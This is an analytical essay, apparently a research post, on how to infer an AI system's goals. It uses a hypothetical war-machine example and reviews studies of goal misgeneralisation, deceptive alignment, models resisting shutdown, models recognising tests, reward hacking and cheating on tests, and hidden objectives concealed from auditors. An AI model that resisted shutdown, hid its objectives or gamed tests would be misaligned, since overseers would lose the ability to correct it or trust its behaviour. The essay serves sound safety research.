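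Another objection is that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want its reward. Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, whether or not the agent ever represents reward. This barely weakens the argument of Hubinger and colleagues, who also expect the two objectives to differ, but it is a reason not to infer the drilled machine's goal directly from its scoresheet. Still, Hacker-Opus is evidence that a model can come to seek reward, at least if its training offers enough chances to cheat for it, so developers can't safely assume that a model won't.

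### Will capable systems know better?

Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree, but he doubts that this leads to catastrophe. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous machine would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. He thinks no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many depend on very simple systems. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train in more environments, as it does in people. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, its answer explained why that would be a mistake.

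The calculation about peaceful simulations partly supports him, because the machine that reasoned better needed fewer of them. But this support holds only while the machine's goal can still change. Once a machine has the wrong goal, better reasoning helps it pursue that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with separate models of the world and of reward. If the model of reward is biased, improving the model of the world can make goal misgeneralisation worse.

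Some misaligned machines behave well because of their mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that cleaning completely destroys dirt. It will keep a room spotless until it learns that the dirt still exists after it is removed.

GPT-4o's answer, like its answer about the cancer cure, is better evidence of what it knows than of what it would do. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always met friends in restaurants. During a pandemic, it knows that she would prefer a video call but still tries to talk her into going to a restaurant. Similarly, many people understand what evolution selected for and still use birth control.

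Thorstad's point about wide experience is a good one for keys and chests, but it is less reassuring about a machine that will work in conditions no training has covered. Shah and colleagues note that some features always stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war. In the drilled machine's training, an enemy was always present, and a developer would have to be unusually thoughtful to list all the other fixed features.

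These replies show that capability doesn't guarantee good goals, but they don't show that catastrophic goals are likely. Of the examples here, Hacker-Opus comes closest to a capable system with a dangerous learned goal. But its developers deliberately chose tasks that rewarded cheating, so the fault began in the rewards, and the model attacked things only in simulations. Thorstad can reasonably keep asking for better evidence.

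### Retraining the drilled machine

If training gave the drilled machine its goal, what it does after the last enemy has gone depends on what exactly it learned.

| What training left in the machine | What it does in a quiet galaxy | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to certain sights | Builds when it sees a radar screen or a fleet, perhaps including its own | Peaceful simulations with radar screens and fleets in them |
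| An army as its mesa-objective | Keeps building, finds new methods if the old ones fail, and opposes disarmament | Simulations in which armies and safety come apart, early in training |
| The same objective, with deceptive alignment | Disarms in exercises and rearms when it expects no more retraining | Selection that also examines how the network reaches its decisions |
| A goal of scoring well | Builds if it thinks the grader favours armies | A better score and fewer chances to cheat |

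To fix the first two, the developers need to break the link between arming and reward. They need simulations with no enemy, and also simulations in which an army makes people less safe, for example because it frightens the neighbours into attacking. Varying just 2% of levels helped in CoinRun, which is encouraging, but the researchers there knew which feature to vary.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why that knowledge matters. To guarantee the right goal, training would have to include situations that penalise every wrong goal that is easier to learn. If goals that are shorter to write down are easier to learn, a goal that takes 20 bits has about a million easier alternatives, and one that takes 40 bits has about a trillion. The goal of keeping people safe presumably takes many more bits to specify than the goal of having an army.

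Developers of language models have tried an easier method: asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt telling them that they were malicious, evil assistants. Without such a prompt after training, the models very rarely showed the wider misalignment. A second paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used training that favoured replies that were both playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brevity during training, the model afterwards kept almost all of the playfulness but picked up almost none of the brevity.

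By analogy, the developers could tell the drilled machine in every simulated war that it is a warmonger, and hope that it stops being one when they stop telling it so. But *Inoculation Prompting* also found that prompts could still bring out the misalignment. "You are evil" did so easily, and even "You write insecure code" did to some degree. A guardian machine trained this way might stay peaceful for years, until an operator gave it an order similar to those in its simulated wars.

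## What behaviour can and cannot show

If a guardian machine has kept the peace for years, we cannot tell from that record alone whether it has no goal of building armies or has one that no situation has yet triggered. Some pairs of goals even produce the same behaviour in every situation that anyone could arrange.

### Two rewards, one policy

Suppose developers reward one guardian machine for keeping people safe. They give another the same reward plus a bonus that depends on its army. Whenever this machine goes from situation s to situation s′, the bonus is

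F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any number that depends only on the situation. Here it is the number of warships. As before, γ determines how much future rewards count, and we can set it to 0.9 per year.

If the machine starts with no ships and builds ten, it gets a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. In each later year that it keeps them, the bonus is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. After discounting, these yearly losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which cancels the first bonus. Scrapping the ships doesn't help, because the machine then loses 10 in one year, which equals the discounted total of the losses it avoids.

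The same thing happens whatever the machine does. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each term after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. As long as γ is below 1 and the fleet's size is bounded, the last remaining term shrinks to zero. That leaves only Φ(s₀), the number of ships at the start, which no policy can change. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the policy that was best without it is still best with it.

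Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved that a bonus of any other form may change which policy is best, unless we assume more about the environment or the bonus only rescales the original reward. A flat point per ship per year is a bonus of this other kind, and a machine that received it might well build ships just to collect the points.

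Watching the machine learn may not reveal the bonus either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives such a bonus with one that receives none but starts with correspondingly higher estimates of how good the high-potential situations are. For several learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout, and under a broad range of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

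If the machine with the bonus plans perfectly, the bonus never changes its choices. The only trace of the army is then a line in the reward, and we shouldn't conclude from it that the machine secretly wants one. The bonus matters more if the machine plans badly. A machine that looks only one year ahead would count the 9 points but not the losses that follow, so it would build ships that a far-sighted machine might not. To infer what such a machine was rewarded for, we would have to know how well it plans.

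Observing a machine in more situations sometimes helps identify its goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 proof and notes that other researchers reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. But the bonus for warships cancels in every galaxy, so observing the machine in more galaxies would not reveal the bonus.

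### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens when observers don't know how well an agent plans. Their subject is human preferences, but the argument carries over to machines. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy π and includes all the agent's good and bad reasoning, so

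p(R) = π

Observers see only π. Even if they know exactly what the agent would do in every situation, many combinations of p and R fit. Here are three for the guardian machine:

- It values nothing, and its planner builds armies whatever the reward.
- It values each thing it does simply because that is what it does, and always picks the act it values most at that moment.
- It dislikes everything it does and always picks the act it likes least.

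Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination that fits the machine's policy must contain enough information to produce that policy, and the program for each silly one is only a few lines longer than a program for the policy alone. The silly explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

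A sensible explanation probably takes longer to write down, because it has to specify the agent's mistakes, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. An account of someone's real preferences would have to include, for example, the fact that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Their proof about the silly explanations assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could contrive one in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

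Any sensible explanation of a machine's behaviour has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. A machine that wants people to be safe and plans fairly well would act the same as one that wants them to be in danger and plans in exactly the opposite way, so that its actions tend to work against its own goal. The two explanations differ only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planning, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer either.

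Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about one another's motives. If a machine's warships fly and its fleets arrive on time, we can reasonably assume the machine is competent, which rules out the possibility that it always picks what it likes least.

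In a more realistic case, a machine keeps building warships after the enemy has gone. It may want an army, or it may want to keep people safe but be very bad at noticing that the threat is over. We can't tell which from its skill at building ships. Its engineers would need to correct its goal if it wants an army, but its beliefs if it wants to keep people safe.

### Changing the galaxy

Observers who assume that a machine is roughly competent can learn a good deal by changing its circumstances. The table shows what three machines should do if each knows about the change and building ships uses up something it values.

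| Change | Protector | Paperclip machine | Machine with the army as its final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat disappears | Stops building | Stops building | Keeps building |
| A shield protects every person but no factories | Stops building | Keeps building | Keeps building |
| A new enemy weapon makes warships useless | Tries something else | Tries something else | Keeps building |

Removing the threat, the obvious test, is not very reliable because a machine that needs few enough resources to build ships may keep arming against a tiny risk, as the clean-search calculation showed. Of the changes, only the shield distinguishes the protector from the paperclip machine. If warships are made useless, observers don't need to guess what the army is for, because a useless army won't protect people, factories or anything else.

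However, a machine could keep building through all three changes without wanting an army for its own sake. The ordered machine would build useless ships as long as its order stood, so its commanders would have to withdraw the order to test it. The actor might find a doomed fleet even better material for its performance. Each experiment can rule out a purpose only if it makes the army useless or unnecessary for that purpose.

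### Would it stop if people were already safe?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this kind of experiment. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would.

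People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her, and wants the tax deduction. She wouldn't give if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes Y that together explain the choice. If π is the agent's policy and π̂ is some alternative, the main condition is

(expected utility of π) ≤ (expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as π would have left it)

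Y must also contain nothing unnecessary. This rule excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice receives but didn't donate to get. A guardian machine could build its army partly to protect people and partly to obey an order, and observers who removed only one of these reasons might not learn about the other.

The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off, because it would skip any of these steps if the result of that step were guaranteed. By the same reasoning, the protector intends to have an army. It would stop building a fleet if someone gave it one, but so might a machine that wants a fleet for its own sake. To tell the two apart, observers have to guarantee the people's safety, which the army is supposed to achieve. If the machine still builds, safety was not a sufficient reason for building.

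A machine's expected utility is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best by its own standards and changes its policy only when it has something to gain. By this test, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the original CoinRun agent to run to the right, since it kept going even when the coin was directly in front of it. The agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it intended to get the coin.

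They also tried the method on GPT-4, with mixed results. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This fits the idea that the model's first answer was intended to get the user to seek help.

In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user's sentence named it, or the sentence may have changed how the model balanced helpfulness against harm. In both cases, the sentence would have done more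 than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. Similarly, a message telling the guardian machine that everyone is safe might also suggest that its commanders want it to stop.

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a post about diagnosing misbehaviour in language models, reports the same difficulty. The researchers found that carefully changing the prompt or environment was by far their most effective way to check an explanation, but they weren't always sure what a change had altered. They recommend combining several unrelated methods. In one case, they concluded that DeepSeek R1 had deceived in order to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the experimenters had made up and presented as its own.

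### How well does a goal predict?

Ward's experiments give a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified to the extent that it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

To calculate the score, we choose a goal the system might have. For each level of success at that goal, we work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to assume as little as possible. We then take the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

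Suppose a mouse has to go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do exactly that, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, whatever its direction.

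The method allows for an agent that pursues a goal clumsily, which is some progress on the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. But it treats mistakes as random. A machine that consistently overestimates its enemies always errs in the same direction, so it could easily score as having a goal of building armies.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to the guardian machine if its decisions can affect people's safety only by affecting the army. If we allow any utility function over each of these outcomes, the machine's score for the army is then at least as high as its score for safety. They call such a means a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent's behaviour makes it look like a final one. The theorem no longer applies once a shield or a treaty could also keep people safe, so observers who want to learn the machine's goal should make sure that it has such alternatives.

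Even then, the score can mislead. MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent in a small grid world for reaching any of one to four goal squares. As they added squares, the agent's score for its true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate effort. They also searched for the goal that gave the highest score, and that score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those. A protector that could keep people safe in four ways, but found building an army the quickest, might likewise look as if it wanted an army.

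Observers must also run the machine in its environment to calculate the score, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The score describes behaviour only in the circumstances observed. The researchers suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely coincided with them, but leave this to future work.

### The mouse with no cheese

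Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such scores can be objective. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where no route is better than any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues give every mouse in this maze a score of 0, since they proved that an agent can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all the mice are equally directed towards the cheese.

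A machine that searches an empty galaxy will find no threats whichever star it visits first, so its results can't show whether it is looking for them. The order of its visits could still be informative if it went to the likeliest hiding places first, but then we would be judging it by what it expected to find. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures only the evidence for a goal, so a low score needn't mean that the goal is absent. The sensible response is to give the machine something to find, perhaps by placing a decoy fleet where a serious search would find it.

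Another of their examples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. We can't infer the mouse's goal from its ending up there. Likewise, if a war would have broken out whatever the guardian machine did, we can't infer the machine's goal from the war.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A machine that builds warships may want some warships, warships under its own command, warships that can win, or just the activity of building. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by giving the machine a fleet that somebody else commands. But we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, so no finite series of tests will rule out every version.

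Engineers don't always need to rule out alternative goals. If they want to know whether the machine will stop when people are safe, they don't need to know whether it wants warships in general or only warships it commands, provided that it would keep building either way. They can describe the goal in as much detail as their decision requires, though a different decision may require more. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this practical use, but ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their measures and to use those measures only in suitable settings.

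They also suggest that an agent may fail to pursue something only because it can't. Before concluding that the protector prefers fighting to diplomacy, we should find out whether it can negotiate. They mention a method that first estimates an agent's abilities from simpler tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend simulations in which researchers would watch how persistent the agents are and how they respond to norms, without deciding what their goals are. They concede a good objection, which is that people may use these agents quite differently in a few years and the simulations would have to anticipate that.

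### What one test is worth

Behavioural tests seldom prove anything, but we can use Bayes's theorem to work out how far their results should change our minds. To take invented numbers, suppose we start with a probability of 0.2 that the guardian machine's army is a final goal and 0.8 that it is a means. We then remove the threat. If the army is a final goal, the machine keeps building with probability 0.9. If the army is a means, the machine still keeps building with probability 0.1, perhaps because it suspects a trick.

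If the machine keeps building, the probability that the army is a final goal becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If the machine stops, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. A single test can therefore make a large difference, but if the machine does not stop, there is still nearly one chance in three that the army is only a means.

Most of the uncertainty is in the 0.1 probability that a protector would keep building. If foundries need so few resources that this probability is 0.5, continued building raises 0.2 only to about 0.31. A second test, such as the shield, could raise 0.69 to 0.95 if it were equally informative and independent of the first. The tests may not be independent, because a protector that rejects evidence of safety would keep building in both.

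The machine may also recognise that it is being tested. If it always recognises tests and stands down during them whatever its goal, we learn nothing, and the probability that the army is a final goal stays at 0.2. If it recognises only half of them, its chance of continuing to build falls from 0.9 to 0.45 if the army is a final goal and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is a means. The ratio is the same, so continued building still raises the probability to 0.69, but stopping now lowers it only to about 0.13. When a machine may be able to recognise its tests, we should therefore give a pass less weight, while taking a failure as seriously as before.

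### The dispute over shutdown

A real dispute has much the same structure. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. The models were solving simple maths problems, and after the third, a message warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. In one version of the test, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported, the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. All the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied, but some of OpenAI's did not.

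These models may have valued their own survival, or they may have wanted to finish the maths. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out which, and counted a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
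|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| The model must comply if it receives a shutdown message | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous. The model had been told to finish its problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, but not which mattered more.

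For the 7% figure, a model that paused to look around and then complied counted as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only models that avoided the shutdown. The 7% is therefore less alarming than it looks, and the two groups' rates are not comparable.

The last condition is the best evidence about final goals because it is close to the experiment that Ward and colleagues describe. Once the model has submitted its answers, it no longer needs to stay on to finish its task. A model that strongly valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to resist shutdown, but Gemini never did in 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, this suggests a true rate of resistance below about 0.3% in that setting.

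The results with clearer instructions are weaker evidence on this point. They show that any preference for survival was too weak to override an explicit order, but a model could have such a preference and still obey. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise say that a mild preference for survival is possible and that this environment is too noisy to detect it.

Gemini may also have treated the shutdown message as a possible test. The researchers used another copy of the model to review its reasoning after the message, and people checked a sample of the results. In the condition without advance instructions, 33% of the failures included doubts about whether the message was part of the real challenge. When the researchers had told the model to comply, 89% of the failures included such doubts. Only 16% of runs failed in that condition, so fewer than 2% of its runs were failures without these doubts.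 However, such doubts can't explain most of the failures in the original condition, so the conflict between instructions is still the better explanation there.

Palisade also tested clearer instructions. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes a prompt that told models they must allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Palisade found that such wording reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance, but it is a less convincing explanation for the resistance that remained after so blunt an order. Even then, a model could disobey to finish some maths without caring about its survival.

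*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people may want to support with these results. The first is that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems probably will unless developers do a lot to prevent it. The third, and most serious, is that some will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results are evidence for the first claim, but the paper suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

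Other work on models' motives supports caution. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact of the test. In a comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of its authors says that their experiments on a related task were evidence against self-preservation as DeepSeek R1's motive. The same was true for o3, but the team was less confident because it couldn't see all of o3's reasoning.

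A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the dispute over a survival drive misses what is worrying. Models can work out that shutdown would interfere with almost any task, and a clear instruction may outweigh this reasoning without removing it. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means a model might think of. Another participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish the present task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiments gave no evidence of such a tendency. The commenter answered that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this reasoning from the present task, since the same reasoning will recur in other tasks.

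These two people largely agree about what happened. Both think the models could have resisted shutdown to finish the maths, so neither claims that the models valued survival for its own sake. They disagree about how strong such reasoning will become as models take on longer tasks, and a test with a handful of maths problems can't settle that. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, proposes a useful next experiment that would raise the stakes or change the shutdown mechanism, without bringing back the ambiguity, to see whether resistance returns.

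A protector might have orders both to keep people safe and to disband its army on request. If its commanders asked it to disband during a war, it would have the same problem as Gemini. They could solve this by saying the request takes priority. But a machine that wanted an army for its own sake might also disband when asked, if it cared even more about obedience. To find out which machine they had, the commanders would need to make everyone safe by other means, without giving any order, and see whether the foundries stopped.

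## What internal evidence can add

Engineers with access to a machine's network can test what it wants without making everyone safe, which would take a lot of resources. They can change only what the machine represents about people's safety and see whether the foundries stop. This kind of work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

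### What would count as finding a goal

A network turns its input into output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Investigators might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the machine builds warships. To call that pattern a goal, they would have to show that it represents some outcome, that the machine uses it to choose actions, and that altering it changes those actions as they predicted.

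*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the last requirement with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered Austin, and they traced activity inside it that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced that activity with activity that stood for California, the model answered Sacramento. If they had misread the original activity, the swap would probably have failed.

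The knowledge of Texas they found in the model is not evidence of a goal. A guardian machine likewise has to represent armies to count the enemy's ships or obey a ban on building its own, so finding that representation would not show that it wants an army. Barez and colleagues note that researchers catalogued a great deal of information in networks' activations between 2016 and 2019, and urge caution about what its presence proves.

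Changing the machine's goal should affect its behavior differently from changing one of its beliefs. If engineers change its belief about where the enemy is, it should pursue the same outcome in a different way. Changing its goal should instead lead it to use the same beliefs to pursue a different outcome.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The clearest experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent built without a separate model for predicting the results of its moves had still learned to plan.

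A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the agent had evidently worked the information out.

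These predictions, taken over the whole board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that wouldn't work. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start.

They then altered the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. A probe has a list of numbers, w, for each answer it can give, so the researchers added the list for the answer they wanted to the activations, g, for a particular square:

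g′ = g + w

The researchers added the list of numbers for "never" along the short route and the list for the right direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size.

| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
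| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied a good deal from one set of random numbers to another, but the difference is still large.

Altering the activations mattered because a probe can predict behaviour without identifying its cause. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested a wider range of probes on a similar agent. Most predicted well, but only the probe for box directions could be used to strongly affect what the agent did.

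Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation is the weakest part of the case because it consists mainly of examples. The agent still seems to search, as a mesa-optimiser does, but the experiments did not isolate an internal objective that guides the search. The researchers changed the agent's route but not its destination, so the boxes still ended up on the targets in every successful attempt. Engineers who made a guardian machine move its shipyards from Mars to Titan would likewise learn that it plans, but not why it builds ships.

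### What a goal probe may have found

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness more directly. They reasoned that an agent rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded everywhere. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained copies of Llama 2 on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of one) in a text, and others from a single token chosen at random.

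A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations. It still worked on copies trained on another set of maths problems, and it placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the two extremes.

The classifier clearly detected something about how the models were trained, but not necessarily a goal. Models that learn from one token in each text get much less feedback, and their activations might differ for that reason alone. Suppose developers score one guardian machine every day and another only at the end of each war. A classifier might separate the two perfectly even if both had the goal of building an army, or if neither did. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which models are goal-directed.

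Such probes assume that a goal leaves a recognisable trace inside a system, and Rajcic and Søgaard object to this assumption. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on one could fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Similarly, the protector might track the total in a population register. Its engineers would find a number that the machine tries to keep high, but would have to look outside the machine to learn that the number counts people.

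Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

I think this goes too far. Their probes examined weights, whereas the Sokoban researchers probed the activations of a running network and found plans they could alter. But the Sokoban researchers trained their probes on the same agent they were studying. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right about the variety of internal means, engineers may have to start again with each new guardian machine.

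### Looking for an objective that somebody hid

In an auditing game, one group plants an objective in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing in advance what to look for. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams, three of which succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The audited model exploited their biases and concealed that it was doing so.

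Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3. They first trained the model on invented documents that described about fifty biases of reward models, such as a taste for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, and finally to conceal this under questioning. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the second stage, so it seems to have learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, and not just a set of separate habits.

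In two of the methods from the original game, auditors had the model write as somebody else. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it composed the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both methods failed almost completely once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

The researchers then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or urging people to vote, and also when the model read the invented documents. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might easily have ignored it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an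 audit team.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents so that the game could be repeated many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data mattered most for winning. The search makes the game much easier because the invented documents describe the biases outright. Developers can't count on finding such documents for a goal that nobody planted.

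Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which auditors looked for a model's hidden motivation without access to its training data. A natural language autoencoder uses two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases. Auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement, but auditors using the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

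*AuditBench* covers many more cases: 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, without looking inside the target.

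Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models with the stronger kind, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

Sometimes the agent failed to use a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and more capable investigators may make better use of such clues.

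*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result. The researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an imaginary dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. In all six runs, the internal feature for the planted objective ranked first. However, they ranked the features by comparing text that showed the objective with text that didn't, so auditors of a guardian machine would first have to discover which situations bring out its objective.

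### Planted and unplanned goals

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. As *AuditBench* explains, the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model, while a goal that develops over the whole of training could be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with implanted behaviours would help as much with natural ones. The drilled machine's goal, if it has one, is natural in this sense, because its developers never meant to teach it to arm in peacetime.

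One encouraging case involves a behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Šekrst and Geld report that the natural language autoencoder's explanations seemed to describe an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. The behaviour was a strange habit rather than a goal, but the case shows that evidence from inside a model can sometimes help trace the source of its behaviour.

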